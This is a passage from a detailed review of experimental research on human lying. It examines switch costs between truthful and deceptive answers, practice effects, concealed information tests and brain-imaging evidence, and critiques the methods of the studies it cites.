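This is good evidence that people start from the truth when told to answer yes/no questions falsely. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of lies. In a 2003 study by Walczyk and colleagues, 76% of participants said they had lied on yes/no questions by giving the opposite of the truth, and 70% said they had started from the truth when lying in answer to open questions. Debey and colleagues caution that such reports may only reflect what people believe about how they lie.

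### Using the truth and suppressing it

If liars suppress the truth after using it, some of that suppression might carry over and slow the next truthful answer. Debey and colleagues report evidence that liars do suppress the truth. They separately divided each person's truths and lies into quarters by speed, then calculated the lie effect within each quarter. Differences between conditions normally grow as responses slow down. Suppression takes time to build up, so if people suppress the truth, the lie effect should stop growing or shrink among their slowest responses.

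In the experiment on laboratory activities, the half of the students with large lie effects showed the normal pattern, in which the effect grew from the fastest quarter to the slowest (136, 218, 294 and 363 ms). In the other half, the effects were 68, 84, 45 and −86 ms, so lies in the slowest quarter were on average faster than truths, although this difference fell just short of significance. The researchers take this as a sign that people who are good at suppressing the truth lie more efficiently.

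A reviewer objected that dividing people by the size of their lie effect could create such a pattern by itself. When the researchers simulated data without any suppression, the difference shrank for the slowest responses in 24% of runs, and significantly in 7%. The researchers still favour suppression as the explanation, partly because log-transforming the response times reduced the problem. But the objection has some merit, and grouping people by a separate measure of suppression would be a more convincing test.

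Equal switch costs are compatible with suppression if people suppress the true answer to a question but not the task of telling the truth. A student who lies about being a student has to hold back "yes", but the next question has its own true answer, which may be "no". Holding back one answer does not obviously make it harder to recall the truth about something else. Förster recommends that future research distinguish between the activation, passive decay and active inhibition of the truth. The equal switch costs are evidence mainly against lasting inhibition of truth-telling as a task.

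### Switch costs that survive an unrelated task

In *The dishonest mind set in sequence* (2016), Foerster and her colleagues tested whether honest and dishonest responding behave like two task sets. They found a robust switch cost between honest and dishonest answers when one yes/no question quickly followed another. The switch cost remained in a second experiment, in which people did an unrelated task between questions.

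The intervening task should have removed several possible sources of the switch cost. If people dropped the instruction to answer truthfully when they turned to that task, they would have to load a task set from scratch at the next question, whether they were told to answer truthfully or to lie, and switches would take no longer than repeats. The remaining cost suggests that the earlier task set stayed active during the intervening task. It also makes it less likely that the cost comes from a brief trace of the last keypress.

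The remaining cost could instead come from memory for the cue. If each instruction had a single colour, as in the group's later experiments, people may have recognised a repeated colour faster because they had just seen it on the previous question.

The same pattern appeared in three later experiments by Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2022), in *Post-execution monitoring in dishonesty*, again with an unrelated task after every question. They report it as a smaller lie effect after a lie than after a truth, which is another way of describing switch costs:

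(lie after truth − truth after truth) − (lie after lie − truth after lie) = switch cost into lying + switch cost into truth

With the invented response times used earlier to define the switch cost, the lie effect is 260 ms after a truth and 80 ms after a lie. The 180 ms difference equals the sum of the two switch costs, 100 and 80 ms. A reader can therefore use the two lie effects to calculate the total switch cost from a paper with no mention of switching, but can't tell how much of the total comes from each direction.

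Foerster and colleagues explain the pattern differently. They suggest that overcoming the truth once puts people in a state that makes it easier to overcome again, much as people handle a misleading stimulus better just after dealing with another. In an earlier study by the same group, the lie effect disappeared or reversed after a lie. If their explanation is right, the switch cost into lying partly reflects how much easier the second of two consecutive lies is, a benefit that a person who tells one isolated lie never gets. The subtraction gives the same result under both explanations, so these data alone are not enough to choose between them.

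### Why time to prepare can make the costs unequal

In the third experiment in *The dishonest mind set in sequence*, people had time to prepare for the next instruction, and the switch costs in the two directions were now unequal. The equal costs found in Ghent may therefore occur only when people have little time to prepare.

Preparation can have this effect even if the costs are equal without it, because the residual part may differ between the two directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both switches cost 90 ms when people are unprepared:

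| | Removable by preparation | Remaining | Total without preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch into lying | 60 ms | 30 ms | 90 ms |
| Switch into truth | 30 ms | 60 ms | 90 ms |

Full preparation leaves costs of 30 and 60 ms. The asymmetry was there from the start, but two opposite differences concealed it.

These numbers are based on the assumption that preparation helps more with lying than with telling the truth. This is plausible because someone who expects to lie can prepare the second step before hearing the question, whereas preparing to tell the truth may involve little more than waiting for the effect of the last lie to fade. If so, prepared switching between truth and lies would show the usual asymmetry, and the two-step account would explain less than it seems to. Swapping the two rows would reverse the asymmetry. The abstract of *The dishonest mind set in sequence* describes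 the costs as asymmetrical without specifying which is larger.

Outside the laboratory, people who have planned a lie may not have planned for returning to the truth. Preparing for only one switch would make the two switch costs unequal, even if they would be equal with equal preparation.

### Whether the cost comes from dishonesty or from negation

A false answer to a yes/no question is the negation of the true one. A child playing a game of opposites also answers "no" when the right answer is "yes", without deceiving anyone. If the child would show the same costs as a liar, those costs are evidence about negation and may have nothing to do with honesty.

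The fourth experiment in *The dishonest mind set in sequence* added a control condition to address this. Foerster and her colleagues concluded that negation accounts for most of the effects they had observed. They regard negation as an inherent part of dishonesty rather than a flaw in the experiments, because a person who answers a yes/no question falsely has to negate the truth somehow. This fits the Ghent account well, with negation as the second step.

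An honest speaker who had to alternate between answers and their opposites would probably show most of the slowdown seen when people switch between truth and lies. Some of the slowdown may be specific to dishonesty, but instructed lies are poorly suited to revealing it because they give guilt and fear of being caught little chance to affect response times. A small effect of dishonesty in these experiments is therefore little guide to how large it would be for someone with something to hide.

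The result also means that the measured switch cost is more relevant to denials than to invented stories. A person can lie in response to "Did you take the money?" by negating the truth. But "Where were you last night?" has many false answers and no single opposite, so a person who lies has to rule out the truth and then find something else to say.

On the other hand, the importance of negation makes research on neutral tasks more relevant. If the switch is mostly between "give the answer" and "give the opposite", it resembles the rule changes that people have practised for thousands of trials in those studies, so there is less reason to expect practice to affect it differently. Those results suggest that practice would probably shrink the cost of switching between truth and denial without quite removing it.

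### Slowing in the next task after a lie

Lying can affect people even after they have answered. In the second experiment in *The dishonest mind set in sequence*, a dishonest answer unexpectedly made people adopt a more liberal response criterion in the unrelated task that followed, meaning they needed less evidence before responding. In the three experiments of 2022, Foerster and colleagues looked instead for signs that people were still checking their lie after telling it. Such checking should slow them down if the next task starts immediately.

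In the first of these experiments, 32 people answered each question and then judged whether a tone was high or low. The tone came immediately after their answer or one second later. People judged the immediate tone 12 ms or 6 ms more slowly after a lie than after a truth, depending on when they received feedback about errors. The difference disappeared when the tone came one second later.

The second experiment used letters instead of tones. Among 48 people, responses were 7 ms slower after a lie than after a truth when the letter appeared immediately, and 5 ms slower when it appeared one second later. The overall difference was borderline significant. The third experiment, with 64 people, returned to tones and always presented them immediately. Responses to the tones were 11 ms slower after a lie, a clearly significant difference, and lies took 150 ms longer than truths. Error rates in the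 tone task were almost identical after truths and lies, so people had not simply slowed down to be more accurate.

An experiment the group published in 2019 found no such slowing. There, the tone played only if the answer to the question was correct, so people who heard it knew they had succeeded and may have stopped checking sooner. The 2022 experiments do not support this explanation well, because changing the timing of the error feedback made no significant difference to the slowing. The earlier result may also be due to chance, since an effect of about 10 ms is easy to miss.

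It is also uncertain whether checking causes the slowing, since people might slow down because they become more cautious after a lie. Foerster and colleagues tested the checking explanation in follow-up experiments by making the tones harder to tell apart. They reasoned that people could finish checking a lie while still working out which tone they had heard. The slowing appeared again, but the test was inconclusive because the harder tones did not prolong perception as intended. The researchers still prefer the checking explanation, partly because increased caution after an error takes time to develop, while the slowing after a lie was strongest without any delay. The more liberal criterion in the earlier study appeared 400 ms after the lie, so the two aftereffects may occur at different times. The researchers also accept that any difficult response, honest or not, might produce the same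 slowing.

Although the slowing is small, it could distort a comparison of the two switch costs. Suppose that the true switch cost is 90 ms in each direction and that people give any answer 11 ms more slowly after a lie. A truth after a lie then takes 11 ms longer, which raises the apparent cost of switching to truth to 101 ms. A lie after a lie also takes 11 ms longer, but this is the baseline for switching to lying, so the apparent cost of that switch falls to 79 ms. The 22 ms difference looks like the usual asymmetry but is not caused by changing task sets.

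The Ghent experiments found no asymmetry between the two switch costs. In the data on laboratory activities, the next question came 300 ms after the answer, and some of the slowing after a lie may have worn off by then. People may also have been slightly slower to switch into lying, with the aftereffect of lying cancelling the difference. The aftereffect doesn't change the total of the two switch costs, because it adds to one exactly what it subtracts from the other.

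### How little practice the participants had

These experiments are short. The table lists the practice questions that people answered before scoring began and the number of test trials.

| | People analysed | Practice questions | Test trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors, first experiment | 26 | 36 | 480 |
| Distractors, second experiment | 49 | 20 | 384 |
| Laboratory activities | 34 | 12 | 640 |
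| Question then tone, first experiment | 32 | 8 | 640 |
| Question then letter | 48 | 8 | 320 |
| Question then tone, final experiment | 64 | 8 | 320 |

In the laboratory-activities experiment, the lie test took about 20 minutes. With random order, each student switched between honest and dishonest answers about 320 times, and roughly half of those switches were into lying. The people who learned to switch between circles and tones did about seven times as many mixed trials and still had a small switch cost at the end.

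The truth-lie experiments therefore measure switch costs in beginners. They also average over the whole session, so their results would not show whether the cost had halved between the first block and the last. The students in the laboratory-activities experiment completed four blocks of 160 scored trials, which would be enough to roughly compare early and late switch costs, but far too few to show whether the cost lasts.

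## What practice at lying changes and what it leaves

Johnson, Barnhardt and Zhu (2005), in *Differential effects of practice on the executive processes*, judged that even thousands of practice trials would probably not make lying as easy as telling the truth. Their own participants did only two blocks of 145 trials in each of three conditions. They memorised a list of words and were then asked, about these and other words, whether each was on the list. They always told the truth in one condition, always lied in another, and mixed truths and lies in the third, called "random deceptive".

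Practice made people faster in all three conditions, but lies sped up slightly less than truths, so the gap between them grew slightly. With invented numbers, truths might go from 700 to 640 ms and lies from 850 to 795 ms, which raises the gap from 150 to 155 ms. Johnson and colleagues also recorded a brain signal that researchers associate with monitoring one's own responses. It weakened as people practised telling the truth but not as they practised lying.

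The claim about thousands of trials concerns the difficulty of lying, not the cost of switching. In the blocks where people always lied, they never had to switch from truth to lie, so the difficulty that remained there can't be a switch cost. The random condition is more relevant because, if it mixed truths and lies unpredictably, its lies should have carried both a mixing cost and some switch cost. Performance on those lies did not reach the level of the truths either, so there is no sign that mixing and switching had become much easier by the second block. But two blocks are very little training, and an average of this kind could easily hide a modest reduction in the switch cost.

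Van Bockstaele and colleagues also object that the same participants did truthful and deceptive blocks in random order. Each truthful block may therefore have undone what participants had learned in the previous deceptive block.

### Three sessions of half truths and half lies

In *Practice Effects, Workload, and Reaction Time in Deception*, Vendemia, Buzan and Green (2005) had people practise over three sessions. Participants read true and false sentences about themselves and answered half truthfully and half deceptively, depending on the colour of the sentence. Lies took longer than truths, and the difference stayed constant across sessions. According to Van Bockstaele and colleagues, the difference in errors between lies and truths did shrink, so practice may have made people better at lying without reducing the extra time it took.

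This study comes closest of all the practice studies to testing whether a switch cost lasts, because people alternated between truth and lies in several sessions. But a constant lie effect is almost no evidence about switching in such a design. If practice reduced the switch cost equally in both directions, lies and truths would speed up by the same amount and the gap between them would not change.

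The result does count against the idea that a few sessions of lying on command are enough to make lies as fast as truths. Van Bockstaele and colleagues reply that people who lie half the time are not really being trained to lie, since they practice telling the truth just as much. This is a fair point about whether lying can become the dominant response, but it matters less for a study of switching, where practice at both tasks is desirable.

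### One session with different amounts of lying

Verschuere and colleagues reported in 2011 that the lie effect nearly disappeared in people who lied on 75% of trials. But they measured it only while lies were that frequent, so nobody knew whether the reduction would last once truths and lies were equally common again. *Learning to Lie* added a phase before the training and another after it.

Three of the 45 students made too many errors and were excluded, which left 42, with 14 in each of three groups. After 24 warm-up trials, the students did 180 baseline trials, 540 training trials and 180 test trials. All groups lied on half of the questions at baseline and at test. During training, the frequent liars lied on 75% of them, the controls on 50% and the frequent truth-tellers on 25%. Nobody told the students about these percentages.

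The trained questions are the set that the frequent liars always answered falsely during training. The frequent truth-tellers always answered them truthfully, and the controls did each half the time. On the other set, the balanced questions, every group gave equal numbers of truths and lies throughout. The lie effects, in milliseconds, were:

| | Baseline | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced questions** | | | |
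| Frequent liars | 222 | 53 | 180 |
| Controls | 148 | 145 | 171 |
| Frequent truth-tellers | 163 | 239 | 127 |
| **Trained questions** | | | |
| Frequent liars | 111 | – | 24 |
| Controls | 226 | – | 131 |
| Frequent truth-tellers | 189 | – | 269 |

(The trained questions have no lie effect during training, because two of the groups answered them in only one way.)

During training, frequent liars were only 53 ms slower on the balanced questions when they lied than when they told the truth, while frequent truth-tellers were 239 ms slower. This difference between the groups disappeared as soon as truths and lies were equally common again. Error rates during training were also higher for lies than for truths, by 0.6 percentage points among frequent liars, 2.3 among controls and 5.3 among frequent truth-tellers, but at test the three groups no longer differed significantly.

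The groups still differed at test on the trained questions. The frequent liars lied almost as fast as they told the truth, while the frequent truth-tellers were 269 ms slower when lying.

### Particular answers or a general skill

The training phase required 324 lies from a frequent liar, compared with 216 from a control and 108 from a frequent truth-teller. The frequent liars had no advantage on the balanced questions immediately afterwards, although they should have had some if lying were a general skill that improves with use. A difference remained only on questions that students had answered the same way about six times each during training. Learned links between particular questions and particular answers would explain this. Students in the word-and-colour experiments had learned something similar when they memorised a key for each word.

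The controls answered 720 questions during the session, half of them with lies. Their lie effect on the balanced questions was 148 ms at the start and 171 ms at the end, so alternating between truth and lies for that long did not visibly change the extra time that lies took.

However, the groups are too small to rule out a general skill. At test, the lie effect on the balanced questions was 53 ms smaller among frequent truth-tellers than among frequent liars, the opposite of what a lasting effect of training would produce. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, extends to about 130 ms in the predicted direction. The difference during training was 186 ms, so much of it could have persisted without being detected.

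The balanced questions were not new either. By the time of the test, students had answered each one several times truthfully and several times falsely, so they may have had both answers competing in memory. A general skill might be easier to detect with questions people have never seen, but the experiment had none at the end.

On the trained questions, the lie effect fell by 87 ms from baseline to test among the frequent liars, but it also fell by 95 ms among the controls, who had not practised one answer more than the other. It rose only among the frequent truth-tellers, by 80 ms. Errors showed a similar pattern, with the lie effect falling by 4.8 percentage points among frequent liars and 3.2 among controls, and rising by 4.0 among frequent truth-tellers. The data are therefore better evidence that repeating a truth makes it harder to lie about the same thing later than that repeating a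 lie makes that lie easier.

Even this is tentative, because the test of whether the groups' response times changed by different amounts was not significant (*p* = 0.11), and the clear difference in the test phase comes from an exploratory analysis. The corresponding test for errors was significant. Van Bockstaele and colleagues conclude that practice on specific lies has enduring effects and that well-rehearsed lies may be hard to detect. This may well be true, but the comparison with the controls barely supports it.

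A small lie effect can arise in two ways. A student who has answered "Did you drink water?" with the same lie six times may find the lie easier to give, or the truth harder because the false answer comes to mind first. The paper reports only the differences between lies and truths, so either could explain the 24 ms effect.

*Which came first, the truth or the lie?* (Visu-Petra, Jurje and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment suggesting that practising one kind of answer can hinder the other. It used a concealed information test, which measures how people respond to details that only someone familiar with a crime would recognise. One group admitted recognising details of a mock crime in the first block and denied it in the second. The other group did the reverse.

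Lies were slower and less accurate in the group that had told the truth first, even though they had already completed a block of the test, which would normally make them faster. In the group that had lied first, the later truths were less accurate. Both habits therefore seem to have carried over and interfered with answers in the next block. This fits the results of the frequent truth-tellers in *Learning to Lie* fairly well. The results provide little evidence about the switch cost, because each person switched between lying and telling the truth only once, between blocks.

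### Training that removed the lie effect

Hu, Chen and Fu found a stronger effect in 2012, in *A repeated lie becomes a truth?* According to a 2015 paper by Van Bockstaele and colleagues, people trained to respond deceptively ended up with almost no difference between lies and truths in response times or errors. The lie effect remained in people without training.

This result contradicts any strong reading of the 2005 studies, because if training can bring the lie effect close to zero, the extra difficulty of lying on command is not fixed. The result is easier to reconcile with *Learning to Lie*, where the frequent liars showed a lie effect of only 24 ms at test on the trained questions. If Hu and colleagues tested people on the same material they had trained on, memory for particular answers could explain both results.

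A lie effect of zero would not rule out a switch cost. Lies and truths can take equally long on average even if every switch between them slows the response. The lies would then be as fast as truths told under the same conditions, but could still be slower than truths told without switching.

### Why the balanced questions changed during training

The effect on the balanced questions did not outlast the training, so Van Bockstaele and colleagues looked for its cause in the task rather than in anything the students had learned. They offered three explanations, which could all be partly right.

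Switching between truthful and deceptive answers slows people down, and this switch cost mostly affects whichever kind of answer is rarer. It therefore slows truthful answers among frequent liars and lies among frequent truth-tellers, even if nobody has become better or worse at either.

Under the formula for the lie effect, moving from 75% lies to 25% lies increases the effect by the average of the two switch costs. Here the increase should be only about four fifths of that average, because one trial in five was a catch trial and a question after a catch trial is neither a switch nor a repeat. The average switch cost would therefore have to be about 230 ms to produce the whole 186 ms difference between the two groups. That seems too large for switching to be the only cause, since the average lie effect at baseline was only 178 ms. But with 14 people in a group, the true difference could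 plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 340 ms, and a 30 ms difference would need an average switch cost of less than 40 ms.

Another explanation is that people respond more slowly to rare stimuli, as they do in oddball tasks, where one kind of stimulus appears often and another seldom. For a frequent truth-teller, the colour that calls for a lie is the rare stimulus. This would slow every lie, including one that immediately follows another lie.

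The last explanation is goal neglect, in which a person understands a task goal but lets it become inactive. Someone who mostly tells the truth keeps the truth-telling goal active, while the goal of lying fades from disuse. When they then have to lie, they do so slowly and unreliably because that goal is weak.

*Learning to Lie* could not separate these explanations because it varied only the percentage of lies. As lies became more frequent, they also became more likely to follow other lies and more in line with the goal people had in mind. Looking at lies that follow lies would have helped, since a switch cost cannot slow those down, but a frequent truth-teller gave only about 22 such answers during training.

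Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggested two experiments that could better distinguish between these explanations. In the first, truths and lies would come in a predictable order, so switching and rarity should matter less, while goal neglect should matter as much as before. The second would lengthen the pause between an answer and the next question. This would give people more time to prepare, which should reduce the switch cost, but also give the goal more time to fade, which should make goal neglect worse. The effect of training should therefore shrink if switching causes it and grow if goal neglect does. In 2015, members of the team instead made switching equally frequent in all groups. The groups still differed in errors but no longer in response times.

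### No direct test of whether the switch cost lasts

*Learning to Lie* discusses switch costs but does not report switch and repeat trials separately, and the abstracts of the two studies from 2005 mention no such comparison. This was normal at the time, and as late as 2015, *Lie, truth, lie* described the cost of switching between truth and lies as largely ignored in deception research.

Vendemia's laboratory did separate the two kinds of trial in a later experiment, although it was not a study of practice. Vendemia (2009), in *Brain Imaging Research*, an annual report to the US Army that did not go through peer review, describes 99 students who answered 25 questions four times each. A typical question was who pilots jet planes, and the options were "zebras" and "humans". The colour of the question told them whether to pick the true or the false one. The average response times, in milliseconds,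 were:

| | After a truth | After a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 793 | 876 |
| Lie | 890 | 979 |

Truths took about 80 ms longer when they followed a lie, as expected from a switch cost, but lies were about 90 ms faster on switch trials than on repeat trials, so the two costs add up to roughly zero. The table can be described more simply, without any switch cost, as lies taking about 100 ms longer than truths and any answer taking 80 to 90 ms longer after a lie.

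This conflicts with the experiments from Ghent and Würzburg, which found clear switch costs. Preparation may partly explain the difference. The students saw the coloured question for three seconds and a fixation point for one second before the two options appeared, so they had plenty of time to change tasks and decide on their answer. But preparation would not explain why a lie slowed the next answer so much after such a long delay, when in the Würzburg experiments the slowing was only about 10 ms and weakened within a second. The error rates have the same unexpected pattern as the response times, which makes it less likely that the two averages for lies were swapped by mistake, although swapping them would give costs of about 80 and 90 ms, very close to the equal costs found in Ghent. These figures are probably too uncertain to rely on much until someone replicates them.

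No experiment appears to have tracked the cost of switching between truth and lies over several sessions, though one may exist. Vendemia, Buzan and Green ran several sessions but reported the lie effect, not the switch cost. The Ghent and Würzburg experiments measured the switch cost but lasted only one session. The claim that the cost persists after long practice is therefore an inference from the costs beginners show when they alternate between truth and lies, and from the small costs that remain after long training on neutral tasks.

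The inference is reasonable, particularly if lying on command mostly means negating the right answer, which is a rule change much like the ones people practise in those tasks. It is stronger for new questions than for rehearsed ones, because people who have memorised an answer may not need to apply a rule. It doesn't show how large the remaining switch cost would be, so the source of any figure in milliseconds for practised liars is worth checking.

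Some of the missing evidence may already exist in old data. If the trial-by-trial records of the three-session study survive, someone could sort the answers by whether the previous answer was truthful or a lie, then compare the switch costs in the first and last sessions. The controls in *Learning to Lie* would be a second, weaker source. Each switched between truth and lies on consecutive questions about 290 times, including around 58 times at baseline and 58 at test. That is enough for a rough comparison over one session, but with 14 people it would detect only a large change.

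## Evidence from switching ability, added tasks and brain recordings

Predictions about practised liars rely on training studies with neutral tasks, so they would be more reliable if lying used the same switching ability as those tasks. Researchers have looked for evidence of this by comparing good and bad switchers, giving liars a second task, and recording brain activity. Most results are compatible with the idea, but few separate switching from the other mental work involved in lying.

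### A test with mostly honest answers

Much of this research uses the concealed information test, in which a guilty person denies recognising details of a crime. *When Interference Helps* (Visu-Petra, Varga and colleagues, 2013) used a version based on response times. Participants committed a mock crime, playing a psychology student who had to retake an exam. They logged into the course's email account with a password the student had seen on the professor's desk, and forwarded the exam questions to themselves. Afterwards they had to hide their knowledge of five details, including the password and the name of a café.

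The test showed two-word phrases one at a time, and participants pressed "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether they recognised each one:

| Phrases | Trials | Required key | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five details of the crime (probes) | 20 | No | Lie |
| Five phrases memorised just before the test (targets) | 20 | Yes | Honest |
| Twenty unfamiliar phrases (irrelevant items) | 80 | No | Honest |

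An innocent person has no reason to respond differently to probes and irrelevant items, but a guilty person usually takes longer to deny the probes. The targets prevent people from pressing "No" every time without reading.

Only one answer in six is a lie, so in a random order about five lies in six come straight after an honest answer. The delay on probes could therefore include most of the cost of switching into lying, but it could also arise without any switching. According to Varga (2013), in *Memory detection*, the main explanation is an orienting response, in which a meaningful item captures attention and interrupts what the person was doing. This could slow people down even if they were not trying to lie. Participants can also treat the whole test as one task, "press Yes for the phrases I just memorised", so they would have no tasks to switch between.

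### Whether good switchers lie faster

If concealing knowledge depends on switching, people who switch easily between neutral tasks should be better at concealing knowledge. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which people who were better at switching took less time to lie. However, *Reaction Time-based Detection of Concealed Information in Relation to Individual Differences* (Visu-Petra, Miclea and Visu-Petra, 2011) found that switching ability was related to how accurately people lied, while the ability to inhibit responses was related to how quickly they lied. People with better working memory, the ability to hold and update information over a few seconds, took longer to classify the items.

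Switching ability correlated with different measures of lying in the two studies. Researchers who compare several abilities with several such measures will find some correlations by chance, so the evidence would be more convincing if the same correlation appeared repeatedly.

Another problem is that some people are generally faster than others. In *The “Good Cop, Bad Cop” Effect in the RT-Based Concealed Information Test*, the speed of denying probes correlated at 0.30 with speed on a 0-back task among 48 people. This task only requires people to respond when a particular item appears. It involves no switching and almost no memory, so the correlation may reflect little more than how fast people react.

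Subtracting the time for honest answers doesn't fully remove the effect of general speed. Suppose one person has a switch cost of 100 ms on a neutral task and takes 150 ms longer to lie than to tell the truth. Someone who is 30% slower at everything would have a switch cost of 130 ms and a lie effect of 195 ms. Such differences in speed would make the two measures correlate even if lying didn't depend on switching ability. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that switch costs predict the lie effect among people of similar general speed.

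Even that would not establish the cause, since intelligence or effort during the session could improve both scores. A better test would be to train people to switch and see whether they then lie faster. But the training would first have to improve switching on new tasks, which Minear and Shah's training did not do consistently.

### Why switching ability did not make lies more credible

Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues tested whether switching ability helps people lie convincingly. They recruited 400 adults in Poland and chose topics on which each person had a clear opinion, such as compulsory vaccination or whether people should eat meat. Participants spoke for at least two minutes giving their real opinion on one topic and for at least two minutes arguing the opposite, in either order. They did the same in writing on another topic. Three people judged whether each statement was truthful.

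To measure switch costs, the researchers showed participants number-letter pairs such as "2A" that moved clockwise around four quadrants of a screen. Participants judged whether the number was odd or even when the pair was in the top half, and whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant when the pair was in the bottom half, so the task changed every second trial.

After exclusions, about 320 people remained in each analysis. Their switch costs did not help to predict how credible their spoken or written lies were. Only fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was a significant predictor on its own, and only for spoken lies, where it accounted for about 3% of the variation. The researchers added switch costs to a model that already included intelligence, verbal fluency and memory updating, so the result does not rule out a contribution that switching shares with those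 abilities.

This result is compatible with a relation between switching ability and the speed of lying. The judges read transcripts of the spoken statements, so they could not have noticed a delay of a tenth of a second, or even several seconds. Participants also kept to one false opinion for two minutes or more. They may have mixed in some true material, but they did not have to switch between truth and lies every second or two, as they would in a response-time test. Someone who is slow to switch could have finished switching before the first sentence.

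The measure of credibility was also noisy. Judges correctly identified 50% of written lies and 56% of transcribed ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This noise would weaken any correlation with a mental ability, although it did not hide the effect of intelligence. The more important reason for the difference is probably that what the judges read lacked both delays and frequent switches.

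### What happens when liars also do a second task

If lying and a second task draw on the same limited mental resources, adding the second task should slow lies more than honest answers. In a 2013 experiment, Visu-Petra and colleagues gave participants the ordinary concealed information test and two harder versions, in an order that varied between people.

In the memory version, participants also memorised the last word of each phrase and recalled the words aloud after every third phrase. In the switching version, they pressed the correct key once or twice depending on whether the phrase was in bold or italics. Bold and italics were equally common, and participants had 1.2 seconds to respond before a "Too slow" message appeared.

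The researchers analysed 73 people. Averaged over the three versions, denying a probe took about 70 ms longer than denying an irrelevant item, a figure calculated from the published statistics. The difference was larger in the memory version than in the ordinary test (*p* = 0.04), and larger still in the switching version. But neither addition made it significantly easier to identify individual liars:

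| | Ordinary test | Memory added | Switching added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average standardised delay on probes | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Participants individually detected | 67% | 64% | 68% |
| Separation from innocent people | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The first row compares each person's response to a probe with their responses to similar irrelevant items, in units of standard deviation. The last row is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty person has a larger delay than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would give 0.5. The innocent people were simulated with random numbers. The switching version detected about one more participant than the ordinary test.

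Visu-Petra and colleagues suggest that a few people with very large delays produced the group difference, and they doubt that general slowing explains it. But slowing probably contributed, because people responded more slowly to everything in the harder versions, which normally enlarges such differences.

The switching version also does not isolate the effect of switching, because the researchers did not compare trials on which the typeface changed with trials on which it stayed the same. The extra delay might come from preparing a double press or remembering an additional rule. Participants pressed the wrong number of times more often on probes than on irrelevant items, which is somewhat better evidence of competition. Concealment and the added task therefore seem to have interfered with each other, although this could still be competition for attention in general.

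Inhibition may matter more than switching. Visu-Petra and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Hu and colleagues, who added a task that required inhibition and found that the separation of guilty from innocent people rose from 0.86 to 0.94. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues tested real innocent people, used fewer trials, and kept the added task separate from the test items.

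Adding mental load does not always impair lying more than truth-telling. Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, had students judge general-knowledge statements truthfully or falsely while remembering the last word of each. They expected the difference between truths and lies to grow as students had more words to remember. At the lower loads, students responded faster and followed instructions more often when telling the truth than when lying, but this advantage disappeared at the highest load. The researchers concluded that truth-telling was more vulnerable to load than lying. An added task can therefore make lies easier or harder to tell apart from truths, depending on how demanding it is.

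Participants in the 2013 experiment had only 16 practice trials before each version and then completed 120 test trials. The results therefore show how beginners cope with two demands at once, but not whether the demands would stop interfering with each other after long training.

### Brain potentials during switches between truth and lies

Williams's unpublished University of Tasmania thesis, *Deception detection using a task switching paradigm* (2017), compared switching between truth and lies with ordinary task switching in the same 16 participants. They memorised a list of objects, then told the truth or lied about whether various objects were on it. They also switched between two neutral judgements about similar objects, one about the object's environment and the other about its direction.

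Participants showed a switch cost with both kinds of change. Williams also recorded event-related potentials, which are small changes in scalp voltage after an event. They show, to within milliseconds, when brain activity differs. About 500 to 600 ms after the object appeared, the voltage was more negative on switch trials than on repeat trials. The timing was similar in both experiments.

This is more direct evidence than a correlation between abilities, because Williams compared switch trials with repeat trials instead of just comparing lies with truths. It supports the idea that changing between honest and dishonest answers is a form of task switching. But similar timing does not show that the two kinds of switching use the same process. Different brain activity can produce similar voltages on the scalp, and a positive wave that arrives later on slow trials can look like extra negativity.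 With only 16 people, the experiment was also unlikely to detect modest differences between the two kinds of switching.

The comparison does not isolate dishonesty either, because lying about the list also meant negating the right answer. Williams suggests that the electrical signal might eventually help to detect lies, but people who negated answers without trying to deceive anyone might produce it too. Recording the signal early and late in a long training programme could show whether practice reduces it along with the switch cost.

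### Brain regions that deception and switching share

Brain imaging shows where activity differs, though with much poorer timing. Christ, Van Essen and colleagues (2009), in *The contributions of prefrontal cortex and executive control to deception*, pooled earlier imaging studies to find regions that were consistently more active when people lied than when they told the truth. They then compared these regions with those involved in working memory, inhibition and task switching:

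| Regions more active during deception | Related control functions |
|---|---|
| Dorsolateral prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex | Working memory only |
| Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex | More than one of the three |
| Inferior parietal lobule on both sides | None of the three |

Their abstract names no region that deception shares only with task switching, and it singles out working memory as particularly important. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* (Muñoz García, Gil-Gómez de Liaño and Pascual-Ezama, 2023) cites the work as evidence of an overlap between deception and set-shifting, another name for task switching. That description is fair but omits how unspecific the overlap is. If a region is active during both switching and inhibition, its activity during a lie does not show which of the two the person is doing.

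A later analysis, *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, identified seven regions, including the insula on both sides, and reported a good match with earlier work. The regions therefore seem fairly well established, but it is less certain what people use them for when they lie.

Comparing brain activity during lies and truths is also a poor way to find switching. In a balanced test, subtracting the truths from the lies can cancel the activity due to switching, just as it cancels switch costs in the lie effect. The subtraction could even remove more switching activity than the lies contain, because Muñoz García and colleagues report larger switch costs for returning to honesty than for switching to dishonesty when people in the Würzburg experiment knew which kind of answer was coming. To find activity due to switching, researchers would have to separate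 trials by the previous answer, as Williams did.

Sánchez and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the scalp to alter activity in the inferior frontal cortex, a region linked to both inhibition and working memory. They analysed data from 113 students, who each received one of four kinds of stimulation or a sham treatment. One kind, applied to the right side, made students less reliable at following instructions to tell the truth when the memory load was within their capacity. This is evidence that the stimulation affected honest responding, but the experiment was not designed to separate switches from repeats, so the effect cannot be attributed to switching.

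In all of these tests, people lie on instruction. In *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions* (2009), people could choose whether to overstate their accuracy for gain. Those who cheated showed increased activity in control-related prefrontal regions both when they cheated and when they refrained, while those who behaved honestly showed no additional control-related activity when they passed up the chance to cheat. The cheaters' increased activity when they refrained might come from keeping two options ready, which would make it more like a mixing cost than a switch cost. It might also come from deciding whether to cheat.

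## The cost of lying rarely

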